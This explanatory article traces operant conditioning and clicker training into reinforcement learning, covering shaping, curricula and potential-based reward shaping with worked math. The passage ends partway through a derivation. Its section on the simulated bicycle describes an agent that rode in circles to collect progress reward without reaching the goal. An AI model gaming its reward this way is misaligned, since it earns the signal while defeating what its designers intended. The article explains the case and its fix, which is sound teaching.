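# From clicker training to machines taught by human feedback: what carried over and what was lost

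## Operant conditioning, the clicker and learning machines

In clicker training, the trainer waits until an animal does something useful, clicks a hand-held device at that moment, and then gives the animal food. The click marks the act, and the food makes the animal more likely to repeat it. Dog owners know the method best, but trainers also use it with horses, parrots and zoo animals. It is based on operant conditioning, the kind of learning in which the consequences of an act make that act more or less frequent.

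Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence with some of the same origins. A program tries actions, receives numbers that grade the results, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers. Often the numbers come from a fixed rule, such as a point for winning a game. They can also come from a person who watches the program and signals approval or disapproval, a role roughly like a dog trainer's. From the 1990s, this resemblance led researchers to borrow trainers' words and some of their methods. The two fields use some of the same words for slightly different things, so it helps to learn each vocabulary separately first.

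### Learning from consequences

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in home-made boxes that opened when the cat pulled a cord or pushed a pole. The cats were slow to get out at first, but over repeated trials they dropped the useless movements and escaped faster. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, turned this into the law of effect. When an act is "closely followed by satisfaction to the animal", its connection with the situation grows firmer and the animal becomes more likely to repeat it there. Discomfort weakens the connection. Thorndike defined satisfaction by the animal's conduct, as a state that it does nothing to avoid and often works to keep.

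The law has conditions, and the most important one for trainers is that the result must follow the act quickly. Thorndike asked his readers to imagine four boxes in which the door opens one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds after the cat turns a button. He wrote that the cat would learn the first box fastest and would almost certainly never learn the fourth. The act also has to stand out from everything else the animal is doing. A cat that nudges the button with its nose while clawing at a gap learns less from its escape than a cat that was attending to the button.

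B. F. Skinner, who dominated the field from the late 1930s, stopped referring to satisfaction. He put rats and pigeons in closed chambers with a lever or similar device, gave them food when they operated it, and counted the responses. He defined a reinforcer as any consequence that makes the preceding act more frequent, and a punisher as any that makes it less frequent, regardless of what the animal feels. Each can involve adding something or taking something away, which gives four combinations.

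| | The act becomes more frequent | The act becomes less frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Something arrives | Positive reinforcement: the dog sits, gets a piece of cheese, and sits more often | Positive punishment: the dog jumps at a visitor, gets a squirt of water, and jumps less often |
| Something goes away | Negative reinforcement: a tight leash slackens when the dog steps back to its handler's side, and the dog steps back more readily | Negative punishment: the dog jumps at a visitor, the visitor turns away, and the dog jumps less often |

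"Positive" and "negative" here mean adding and removing something. Negative reinforcement strengthens behaviour, though newcomers often think it is another name for punishment. The dog on the tight leash learns to do something because doing it ends the pressure. Like punishment, negative reinforcement requires something unpleasant. Clicker trainers work mostly in the top left cell of the table, but few stay there entirely. A trainer who turns away from a jumping dog, for example, is using negative punishment.

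When reinforcement stops, the behavior declines, usually gradually. Psychologists call this extinction. A behavior that was reinforced only occasionally generally takes longer to fade than one that was reinforced every time.

### A sound that stands in for food

Food is a primary reinforcer, meaning that it strengthens behaviour without any prior training, but it is slow to deliver. By the time a trainer has thrown a biscuit, the dog that sat has stood up, and Thorndike's condition about time no longer holds. Trainers can solve this with a conditioned reinforcer, a signal that gains its power by being paired with a primary reinforcer.

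Skinner showed the effect in rats. *What's in a Click?* (Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues, 2020) describes how he first paired a clicking sound with food, then taught the rats to press a lever by having each press produce only the click. But every click without food also weakened the association that made the click effective, because extinction applies to signals as well as to actions.

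In these early experiments, the apparatus delivered the consequences. *The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001) traces the change to training by hand to a single day in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. Skinner was working there on a secret project to have pigeons steer bombs by pecking at an image of the target. With two graduate students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, he taught a pigeon to bowl. They rewarded movements that came closer and closer to a swipe at a small wooden ball, until the bird was sending the ball down a miniature alley into toy pins. This method, in which the trainer raises the standard for a reward as the learner improves, is called shaping. Skinner had published a description of such a procedure in 1937 as though he had already used it on rats, but he admitted some forty years later that he had not.

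The clicker reached print in 1951, when Skinner's *How to Teach Animals* explained to readers of *Scientific American* how to train a dog at home. He warned that a delay of even one second destroys much of a reward's effect, so he recommended a sharp sound, such as the noise of a toy "cricket". He advised against a whistle because the trainer has to draw breath first. In his method, the trainer first tosses the dog small pieces of food, no more than once or twice a minute. Once the dog eats them readily, the trainer sounds the cricket just before each piece. Training can start when the dog turns to the feeding spot at the sound alone. The trainer then sounds the cricket for any movement, next for a turn towards a low cupboard, then for a step nearer, and finally for a touch of the nose on the handle. Skinner estimated that this would take even a beginner five minutes or less. He also forbade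 the trainer to touch, coax or talk to the dog, so the dog could learn from the trainer only through the cricket and the food.

Peterson thinks Skinner had probably never trained a dog this way when he wrote the article. A writer for the magazine *LOOK* was also sceptical, and in 1952 brought him a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to teach her to run up a wall. Skinner paired the flash of the photographer's lamp with cubes of beef, then used the flash as the conditioned reinforcer, so each photograph also recorded a rewarded step. Agnes was running up the wall within twenty minutes. This was partly luck, because Dalmatians are keen jumpers and the stripes Skinner had taped to the wall to judge the height of her head seem to have given her something to aim at. The demonstration is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence of how fast it works on an ordinary dog.

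### From fairground hens to dog owners

Keller Breland and his wife Marian, who had also studied under Skinner, had by then turned the laboratory method into a business. Breland and Breland (1951), in *A Field of Applied Animal Psychology*, report that since the spring of 1947 they had been producing trained animals in quantity to advertise farm feed for the food company General Mills. One hen played a five-note tune on a small piano. A pig put dirty clothes in a hamper and pushed a vacuum cleaner. For one display, an endless queue of chicks running up a ramp, they had trained more than 2,500 birds. The salesmen who toured with the animals had a day or two of instruction. The Brelands also taught two people to do the basic training, one of them a high school graduate whose trade was radio repair, and both learned most of the techniques in a few weeks. Skill of this kind had always been hard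 to pass on, and the couple put their success down to having a theory to teach from. (They later published an account of how trained behaviour can break down.)

The hens got their grain from an electrically driven hopper, and the paper does not mention a clicker. According to behavioranalysishistory's online history *Modern Training and Clicker Training for Pet Owners*, the Brelands were the first to use one, a tin cricket, on dogs. They promoted it to dog owners in the 1940s and 1950s with little success. Bailey (2019), a systems engineer who worked with the couple, recalls that civilian, police and military dog trainers rejected operant conditioning as too "soft" until the 1980s.

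The method did better with animals that cannot wear a leash. Between 1955 and 1965, several American marine parks took up operant conditioning for their shows, with help from the Brelands. Karen Pryor began using it in the early 1960s as a trainer at Sea Life Park in Hawaii. According to *Function matters*, a review of terms used in clicker research, she learned the technique from a manual by Ron Turner.

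Many people therefore believe that dolphin trainers invented clicker training, but the dates rule this out, since Skinner's article and the Brelands' company both came before Pryor's work with dolphins. Stale Cheerios' *Bob Bailey and Animal Training*, a blogger's notes on one of Bailey's talks, also claims that dolphin training in the 1960s relied largely on punishment. That is a second-hand report from someone close to the rival claimants, so it deserves less weight than the dates.

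Pryor did more than anyone to popularize the method. Her book *Don't Shoot the Dog* (1984) explained reinforcement in language that pet owners could follow. In 1992 she and the trainer Gary Wilkes held their first seminar for dog owners, in San Francisco. During that decade clicker training spread among dog owners and then to horses and other pets. *About Karen Pryor*, a page on her website, records that she died on 4 January 2025, aged 92.

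### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A simple example of a learning machine is a robot on a three-by-three grid of squares with a charger in the top right corner. The robot's state is the square it stands on, and its actions are steps up, down, left and right. After each step it receives a number called a reward, which is 10 if the step reaches the charger and 0 otherwise. Reaching the charger ends the task. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state, such as "go up until you reach the top row, then go right".

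The robot's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much less. Each step of waiting multiplies a reward by γ, so the quantity to maximise is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the next step, r₁ the reward for the step after it, and so on. The value of a state is the total, discounted in this way, that the robot can expect from there onwards if it follows a given policy. A value function assigns such a number to every state. If γ is 0.9 and the robot always takes a shortest route, the values are these:

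| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 9 | 10 | charger |
| Middle row | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Bottom row | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 |

The bottom left square is four steps from the charger. The first three steps earn nothing and the fourth earns 10, so its value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

With these values, the robot doesn't have to plan a whole route. If the robot stands on the centre square, a step up earns 0 now and leads to a square worth 10, so that action is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A step left leads to a square worth 8.1, so that action is worth only 7.29, and the robot goes up. The result depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so only the two squares beside the charger have any value, and on every other square all actions are worth 0. At γ = 1 all eight squares are worth 10, and a detour doesn't reduce the value as long as the robot eventually reaches the charger.

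A learner starts with none of these values and must explore to estimate them from experience. One simple method is to take the action that currently looks best most of the time and occasionally try another. But until the robot first reaches the charger, every reward is zero and it has nothing to learn from. On a grid of nine squares it will soon find the charger by chance, but on a grid of a million it may never find it. Similarly, a trainer who waited for a pigeon to bowl unprompted would wait a very long time.

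The two vocabularies match only in part. Skinner identified a reinforcer by its effect, so a biscuit that doesn't change the dog's behaviour is not a reinforcer. In reinforcement learning, the designer sets the reward in advance, and it is still the reward even if the program learns nothing from it. A single scale also replaces the four cells of the earlier table, so the squirt of water and the visitor's turned back are both low numbers. Discounting is different from the problem that delay caused for Thorndike's imaginary cat, which could not connect the open door with the button it had turned minutes before. The discount factor sets how much a late reward is worth to the learner, even if the learner knows exactly which action earned it.

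### Two routes from animals to machines

Machine builders first took ideas about animal learning from laboratory theory. Andrew Barto, one of the two main architects of modern reinforcement learning, recounts this history in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM. Before digital computers existed, engineers built electromechanical devices modeled on animal learning, including a maze-running mechanical rat in 1935. In 1948 Alan Turing proposed a "pleasure-pain" system as the basis of machine intelligence. The earliest learning program on a digital computer that Barto knows of, from 1954, used a procedure based on operant conditioning. Most researchers then moved to supervised learning, in which a program corrects itself using examples of the right answer.

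The revival began in 1977, when the US Air Force paid for a project at the University of Massachusetts to examine a theory by one of its scientists, Harry Klopf. Klopf held that living things, down to the single neuron, seek to maximise something like pleasure. Not all of the theory stood up, but Barto and his student Richard Sutton kept the idea of learning from evaluation. Barto compares the learner to a filmmaker who sees only the percentage of favourable reviews. The score ranks the film but doesn't show what would have improved it, so the filmmaker has to keep trying things. A dog that hears either a click or no click is in much the same position.

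Sutton had a degree in psychology and read the animal literature closely, which felt like a "secret weapon", he told Crair (2025) in *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*. In an interview, Communications of the ACM's *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Barto explains that their best-known algorithm, temporal-difference learning, draws on the finding that "predictors of reward act as reward themselves". That is very nearly a definition of a conditioned reinforcer, such as the clicker. In March 2025 ACM (2025), the main professional society for computing, announced that Sutton and Barto had won the 2024 Turing Award, its highest honour.

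Crair concludes that reinforcement learning owes far more to the pigeon than to the human mind. This is a fair account of where the central idea came from, but it leaves out much of the mathematics. The framework of states, actions and rewards is the Markov decision process, which came from the study of decisions under uncertainty. Barto and Sutton adapted it to a learner that does not know its surroundings in advance.

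Animal trainers hardly appear in this history. ACM says in one sentence that they have known about learning from reward for thousands of years, then moves on to Turing. Trainers' methods had more influence on researchers in robotics and interactive agents, such as animated characters. These researchers wanted a machine that an ordinary person could teach by watching it and reacting, so they borrowed the marker, the reward for partial success and the rising standard for earning a reward. In the nine-square example, the reward comes from the charger, which always gives 10 immediately on every visit. Here it comes from a person, who may respond two seconds late, praise too freely, or stop praising a step that earned praise an hour earlier because the learner ought to be past it by now.

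## Shaping as a standard that rises step by step

In shaping by successive approximation, a trainer rewards the best of what the learner does now until acts of that quality are frequent. The trainer then raises the criterion, the standard an act must meet to earn a reward, and repeats the process. Earlier steps no longer earn a reward because the learner should be past them.

Skinner gave dog owners a simple exercise of this kind. The owner picks a horizontal line on the far wall and rewards the dog whenever its head rises above it. Soon the dog raises its head above the line more often, and the owner picks a slightly higher one. This works because behaviour varies. The height of the lift differs from one time to the next, and rewarding the higher lifts moves the whole range upwards, so the dog begins to reach heights it never reached before.

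"The best of what the learner does now" can have an exact meaning. *K-Schedules Meet Precision Measurement*, a paper on teaching methods, credits the psychologist Gregory Galbicka with a systematic way to bring objectivity into the art of shaping, the percentile schedule. The trainer ranks the learner's last m responses from lowest to highest and rewards the next response if it beats the one in place k, where

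k = (m + 1)(1 − w)

and w is the share of responses that the trainer wants to reward. With m = 9 and w = 0.4, k is 6, so the next lift of the head earns food if it is higher than the sixth lowest of the last nine. If the dog is not improving, its next lift is equally likely to land in any of the ten gaps around those nine heights. Four of the gaps lie above the sixth height, so the dog earns food 40% of the time. As the dog improves, the criterion rises by itself, and if the dog gets worse it falls.

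Rewarding only a new personal best is much harsher. A dog that isn't improving has a one in ten chance of setting a record on its tenth lift, and a one in a hundred chance on its hundredth. In *Shaping academic task engagement with percentile schedules*, Athens, Vollmer and St Peter Pipkin applied the percentile formula to how long four students stayed engaged in schoolwork. The formula's success depended partly on how many past observations were used to set the criterion.

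A standard set relative to recent behaviour can also rise without anyone intending it. Skinner's example is a busy mother who ignores her child's quiet requests and answers only when the child raises its voice. The child gets louder, the mother gets used to the new level, and she then answers only still louder calls, unaware that she is applying a standard or raising it.

### The pigeon and the hand switch

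With his early equipment, Skinner could not raise the standard for a reward step by step. Rosales-Ruiz (2007), in *Teaching Dogs the Clicker Way*, explains that in 1938 only the lever or another part of the apparatus could operate the feeder, so Skinner changed the apparatus gradually instead. He let each rat get used to the box, then to the food, then to the sound of the feeder, and introduced the lever last. After that, a rat often learned to press the lever after only one reward, or at most a few.

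The bowling pigeon of 1943 was different because a person decided, moment by moment, what was good enough to reward. According to Pryor's *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*, a short introduction to Peterson's history of the episode, the team was passing the time while waiting for government approval of its next steps. Skinner disconnected the feeder's switch and worked it by hand. He fed the bird for looking at the ball, then for touching it, then for pecking it harder.

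Skinner later wrote that "the result amazed us" (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11*, 2022). He added that seeing it led Keller Breland to give up a promising career in psychology to train animals commercially. Pryor writes that Skinner called the process "shaping" straight away, but Peterson notes that the word did not appear in print until 1951, in the article on training dogs at home.

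### When to raise the standard and when to lower it

Skinner's article already contains a rule for returning to an earlier step. If the owner holds out too long for a step towards the cupboard, the dog may stop facing it, and the owner should then "go back and pick it up". Pryor turned such advice into a list. *The Ten Laws of Shaping* tells trainers to raise the criterion in increments small enough that the animal always has a realistic chance of a reward. They should work on one aspect of the behaviour at a time and relax the old standards while they introduce a new one. A trainer who wants a dog to sit both fast and straight would work on speed first, then accept slow sits for a while and reward the straight ones. If the behaviour gets worse, the trainer should "go back to kindergarten" and run quickly through the earlier steps with easy rewards.

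The list has changed since 1984. According to Karen Pryor Clicker Training's *Recognizing New Criteria*, the 2014 version tells trainers to relax old criteria whenever the situation changes, because many had failed to notice that such a change is itself a new demand. The revision also dropped Pryor's law that trainers should reward the current step only some of the time before asking for more, so that the animal would get used to missing a reward. Karen Pryor Clicker Training's *The 10 Laws of Shaping Revisited* now recommends rewarding every act that meets the current standard, because the animal's own variation and the trainer's imperfect timing already produce enough misses.

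Trainers disagree about how long to stay on a step. In *Practices Of Operant Conditioning, or Animal Training*, Bailey (2019) warns that rewards become rare if the standard is too high, and that the trainer is giving away food if it is too low. But he also warns against strengthening intermediate steps more than necessary, because the more often an act has earned food, the more unrewarded attempts it takes to get rid of it. He advises using as few steps as possible. He considers shaping usually slow, and would first look for the behaviour in what the animal already does, or rearrange the surroundings to make it likely. Using few steps leaves the trainer with less earlier training to undo, but the animal may go longer without a reward, a risk that Pryor's small increments reduce. Which problem is worse probably depends on how far the next step is from the last.

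Some trainers use success rates to decide when to change the standard. Stale Cheerios describes a common "eighty percent" rule, under which the trainer moves on once the animal gets the current step right about 80 percent of the time. The dog trainer Jean Donaldson works in sets of five attempts. After four or five successes she moves to a harder step, after three she repeats the set at the same level, and after two or fewer she moves to an easier step.

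Yablon (2024), in *How to Raise Criteria in Shaping*, cites another guideline, a rate of 10 to 15 clicks a minute, but points out that all such rules cover when to ask for more, but not why the animal should offer it. One older answer is to withhold the reward and wait for the extinction burst, the more varied and vigorous behaviour that often follows when an expected reward doesn't come. Yablon, like Pryor's school, finds that this tends to cause frustration. It is often better to teach the missing behaviour separately. A dog that walks onto a bed and sits, but never lies down there, may never have earned a treat for lying down. Spending a couple of days rewarding the dog for lying down anywhere makes it more likely to try this on the bed.

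### A worked example with puppies

An experimenter can't leave these decisions to feel, because two groups of animals would then get different treatment. Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, therefore used a fixed rule to teach shelter puppies to sit for longer and longer. The first standard was one second. Three successes in a row added three seconds, and two failures in a row took three seconds off. If the puppy alternated between success and failure, the standard stayed where it was. A puppy might progress like this:

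| Sits | Standard | What the puppy did | What the standard did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 second | three successes | rose to 4 seconds |
| 4–8 | 4 seconds | success, failure, success, failure, failure | fell to 1 second |
| 9–11 | 1 second | three successes | rose to 4 seconds |
| 12–14 | 4 seconds | three successes | rose to 7 seconds |

Each puppy had at most 50 sits, so one that never failed would face a standard of 49 seconds at the end.

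It is possible to work out how demanding the rule is. Suppose that a puppy at some level succeeds with probability p on every sit, whatever happened on the sit before. The chance that its standard rises before it falls is then

p³(2 − p) / (1 − p + p³)

At p = 0.8 this comes to 86%, and at p = 0.5 to 30%. The break-even point is near p = 0.6, so a puppy that has stopped improving will hover around a sit length it manages six times in ten. At that success rate, someone following the eighty percent rule would not yet have moved the puppy to a longer sit.

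A good sit earned a piece of hot dog, but after every sit, good or bad, the trainer also tossed a different treat across the pen to get the puppy moving again. Even a bad sit therefore led to food, though less directly, which may have blurred the difference between good and bad sits that the rising standard depends on.

### Robots and networks trained by stages

In the early 1990s, researchers began to train machines by shaping them in stages. In 1992 Vijaykumar Gullapalli and Andrew Barto used shaping to teach a simulated robot hand to press a key. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti called their approach "robot shaping". They trained simple behaviours, such as approaching a light, separately before training the robot to choose among them. They usually used a computer program as the trainer, because a person would tire of grading every movement.

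Lisa Saksida and David Touretzky imitated the animal trainer most closely. Most learning programs start from random movements, whereas a dog can already do many things before training begins. Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997), in *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, therefore gave their robot a set of innate behaviours. Each was a sequence of actions with the conditions that triggered it, and the trainer's rewards modified the sequence. *Application of a model of instrumental conditioning to mobile robot control* (Saksida and Touretzky, 1997) describes the robot, Amelia, which had a gripper and a colour camera. All its tasks developed from one innate behaviour, the pursuit of objects. Rewards could change the size or direction of a movement, much as Skinner's rewards turned a peck into a swipe.

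Touretzky and Saksida (1997), in *Operant conditioning in Skinnerbots*, list features of animal training that simple reinforcement learning lacks, including conditioned reinforcers and "shifting reinforcement contingencies", that is, rewards whose conditions change as training proceeds. They tested their model on a memory task for rats and monkeys, in which the animal sees a sample, waits, and then picks out its match. Animals learn this in stages, and so did the model in simulation. Skinner's 1951 article describes a version without the wait for pigeons, using playing cards, and recommends first teaching the bird to peck the sample.

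Training by stages should also save time. Kai Krueger and Peter Dayan examined this in *Flexible shaping* (2009), using a task in which the correct response to a letter depended on the letter before it and on the last digit shown. A neural network that learned the pieces first mastered the whole task faster than one trained on the full task from the start, and the advantage grew as the task required memory over longer stretches.

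Today this idea is mainly called curriculum learning, in which a program trains on easy tasks or examples before hard ones. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) presents a simulated arena in which programs face tests from animal psychology. One test is a version of Skinner's chamber, with a button that releases food. Walls on three sides of the button force the program to approach it from the front. The researchers built a curriculum for this task, citing both Skinner on shaping and recent work in reinforcement learning, and set up training with and without it to measure its effect.

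### Why a teacher must be able to go back

The trainers' advice about returning to kindergarten now has a worked-out explanation, at least for machines. In *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, Tong, Murthy and Reddy (2025) used one program as a teacher and another as a student. The teacher receives only the student's record of successes and failures, roughly the information a dog trainer has. In the main experiment, the student has to learn ten actions in the right order. At level k it earns a reward for getting the first k actions right, and any mistake ends the attempt. Some form of shaping is essential because an untrained student with a 15% chance of choosing correctly at each step would complete the full sequence only about once in 170 million attempts.

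The simplest teacher could only raise the level, and did so whenever the student's recent success rate passed a threshold. This worked reliably as long as the untrained student's chance of success at each step was above about 15%, but failed abruptly below that.

Raising the standard can erase what the student has already learned. Suppose the student has mastered five actions and the teacher now requires six. The student performs the five correctly, gets the sixth wrong and receives nothing. Each such failure lowers the value it has learned for the fifth action, then for the fourth, and so on back to the first, a process called extinction. If the student soon finds the sixth action, the reward restores the lost values. If the sixth action is too hard to find, the student loses the first five before finding it and has to start from the beginning.

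Tong and colleagues then computed a nearly optimal teacher, which estimates the student's hidden state and plans ahead. It kept returning to easier levels before it moved up again. From its conduct they derived a much simpler rule:

- Raise the level when the success rate is high.
- Stay at the level when the success rate is lower but still improving.
- Lower the level when the success rate begins to fall.

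The simple rule did about as well as the planner wherever the planner was practical to run. When students started with a low chance of success, the rule clearly beat four earlier methods that pick the task the student is improving on fastest. It also trained neural networks to follow a scent trail and to find the source of a drifting smell, with a single reward at the end of each attempt.

Gilchrist's rule has the same three options, but it reacts to two failures even if the puppy is improving overall, whereas this one responds to the trend, which seems better. It is less certain that dogs lose old steps the way this student does. Tong and colleagues compare the falling values to a loss of motivation, which is plausible but remains a prediction about animals.

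A similar constraint applies to language models that learn from problems with checkable answers. In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times and learns from the difference between good and bad attempts. If it makes eight attempts with a 50% chance of success on each, it will get at least one success and one failure more than 99% of the time. If the chance is 1%, this happens less than 8% of the time, and in nearly all other cases every attempt fails, which leaves nothing to compare. A problem the model always solves also leaves nothing to compare, so for the training to teach it much, the difficulty has to match the model's current ability and rise as it improves.

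### Changing the task or changing the standard

A curriculum differs slightly from a rising criterion, though both could teach the nine-square robot from the previous section the same route. A curriculum designer might start the robot on the square beside the charger, then move the start further away once it succeeds. An animal trainer would always start the robot in the bottom left corner and change what earns a reward. The robot would first be rewarded for reaching the middle row, later for reaching the top row, and finally only for reaching the charger.

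In the curriculum, the step into the charger earns a reward of 10 at every stage, so what the robot learned first stays true. Under the rising standard, the middle row stops earning a reward when the standard rises. The robot's values are then wrong, and it has to unlearn them while it looks for something better. The ten-action task also has a rising standard, which is why extinction does so much damage there.

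Animal trainers work on both sides of this line. Rosales-Ruiz describes three ways to take a step in shaping: change the response and keep the setting constant, change the setting and keep the response constant, or change how often the behaviour earns a reward. The response usually changes first and the setting last. A dog learns to stay on its mat in a quiet kitchen before it has to do so with visitors at the door.

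Laboratory scientists often call a curriculum "shaping". The rats in *Collinear features impair visual detection by rats* (2011) learned to lick, then to choose between two sides, and eventually to detect a faint pattern on a screen. To pass the stage that taught them how a trial works, they only had to keep up a steady rate of trials. Several later stages required 85% correct over 200 trials or 80% over 500. The researchers also had to guard against rats that advanced without looking. The task kept the same side correct after half of the errors, so a rat that always switched sides after a mistake would be right on 75% of the trials that followed one.

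Curriculum methods have since returned to animal training in a more mathematical form. *Novel and optimized mouse behavior enabled by fully autonomous HABITS* describes a cage in which mice train without a person present. After each trial, a program fits a simple statistical model to the mouse's past choices. It then predicts how each possible next trial would change that model and presents the one that should bring the model closest to the desired behaviour.

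Practical constraints explain much of the difference between the two fields. Tong and colleagues point out that many automatic curricula depend on being able to put the learner in any state, control how it explores or rewrite its rewards at will. A trainer can't start a dog halfway through a somersault, but can always watch the whole animal and decide that what it is doing is no longer good enough. This makes the reward depend on the learner's history. A four-second sit may earn a puppy a piece of hot dog and then, ten minutes later, earn nothing, although the puppy, the pen and the sit are the same. In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, a reward depends on the state and the action, so a program built on that assumption will lower its estimate of the value of sitting when the trainer raises the standard.

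## Reward shaping as extra reward for progress

A designer can avoid that unlearning by leaving the task's own reward alone and adding a second one for progress. In the nine-square example, the robot would earn 10 for reaching the charger throughout training, plus a little for each step towards it. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this reward shaping, or just shaping, although the standard for earning a reward doesn't have to rise.

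### Two meanings of one word

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, had to distinguish the two meanings because they were building TAMER, a system that learns from a person's live approval and disapproval. In a footnote to *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they explain that they use "shaping" as animal researchers do, for training with a rising standard. They add that reinforcement learning researchers sometimes do the same, but more often restrict the word to methods that merge the shaping signal with the task's own reward. Knox, Fasel and Stone had drawn the same distinction a few months earlier in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (2009), and Knox and Stone repeated it in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (2010).

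By the narrower definition, TAMER does no shaping, because it learns only from the person and uses no task reward. Knox and Stone's example of shaping in the narrower sense is an agent that Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal built for a simulated kitchen. The agent added the trainer's signal to the task's reward and tried to maximise the total.

The meaning of "shaping" changed gradually. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, traces the change from Skinner's rats through Dorigo and Colombetti's robots to the present formula, in which an agent trains on the task's reward plus an extra reward (R + F) but its designer still judges it by R alone. Usage was still loose when Randløv (2000), in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, applied the word to something closer to a curriculum. Knox and Stone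 cite a 1999 paper for the narrower meaning. That paper set out when extra reward is safe, soon after an experiment with a simulated bicycle had shown that it could be unsafe.

### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. An untrained program falls over long before reaching the goal, so rewarding it only there would teach it almost nothing. They borrowed from behavioural psychology and gave the program extra reward for riding towards the goal.

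In their first experiments, the agent earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function rewarded riding in circles.

The agent earns reward while the circle takes it towards the goal and loses nothing while it heads away. Suppose the reward is one point per metre of progress, with no discounting. A lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius earns about 40 points, so after 25 laps the agent has as many points as it would get for riding all the way to the goal, and it can keep circling.

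Klassen reduces the problem to four places in a row, here called A, B, C and D, with the goal just beyond D. Each step between two places loses 1 point, and the step from D into the goal earns 100. To speed the bicycle toward the goal, the designer adds 3 points for each step to the right between places. The table compares this with a second scheme that also subtracts 3 points for each step to the left. A lap is a trip from A to D and back.

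| | Task reward alone | 3 extra for each step right | 3 extra for each step right, 3 off for each step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three steps right | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Each of the three steps left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| The whole lap | −6 | +3 | −6 |

Riding straight from A to the goal earns 97 under the task reward alone and 106 under either scheme. But under the first scheme, each lap beforehand adds 3 to the total, so the agent does best by never finishing. Under the second, each lap lowers the total by 6, the same as under the task reward alone.

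### Why potential-based reward cannot pay for a loop

The second scheme gives each place a score, 0 for A, 3 for B, 6 for C and 9 for D, and the agent receives the change in score at each step. (The goal also scores 9, so the last step earns nothing extra.) Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a scheme of this kind is safe for any scores whatever. They call the score a potential and write it Φ (phi). For a step from state s to state s', the extra reward is

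F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the task's discount factor. Their theorem holds that every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

To see why, follow the agent through a run of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra rewards, each discounted by the time at which it arrives:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

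The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The same happens with s₂, s₃ and every later state, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Since the agent's actions cannot change its starting point, the extra reward changes every policy's total by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal.

Ng and colleagues derive the result differently, starting from the equation that relates an action's value to the values of the actions that can follow it. They subtract Φ(s) from both sides and get the equation for the shaped task. The value of every action available in state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

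Leaving γ out of the formula reopens the loophole. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a bicycle rides from A, where the potential is 0, to B, where it is 3, and back. If the agent receives the plain difference in potential, it gains 3 on the way out and loses 3 on the way back. The loss comes a step later and is discounted to 2.7, so the trip yields a net reward of 0.3. With the formula, the agent gains 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 on the way out. It still loses 3 on the way back, which is again discounted to 2.7, so the net reward is zero.

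If a run ends at state sₙ, the sum also includes a last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ). An agent that could end its run by crashing right beside the goal would then keep the credit for getting close. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore sets the potential of every final state to zero. In Klassen's row of places, the goal can keep its potential of 9 because the run can end only there.

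Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant, can make the agent learn a worse policy in some task. So a designer who knows nothing about how the task's world works has no other safe choice.

### Good potentials and bad ones

Every potential is safe, but some speed up learning much more than others. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In the nine-square example, that gives the centre square a potential of 9. A step up, to the square worth 10, then earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and a step left, to the square worth 8.1, earns 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. Every step on a shortest route earns 0, including the last, and every other step brings an immediate loss, so the robot no longer has to look ahead.

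A designer who had that table would not need to train the robot, so in practice the potential is a guess. Ng and colleagues tested such guesses on a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a version where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they based the potential on how many flags it already had.

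Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that such a guess does the same work as a choice of starting values. Many programs keep a table of Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each action in each state will bring. Wiewiora compared two learners. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives the extra reward. The other receives no extra reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. After a step with reward r, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

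r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

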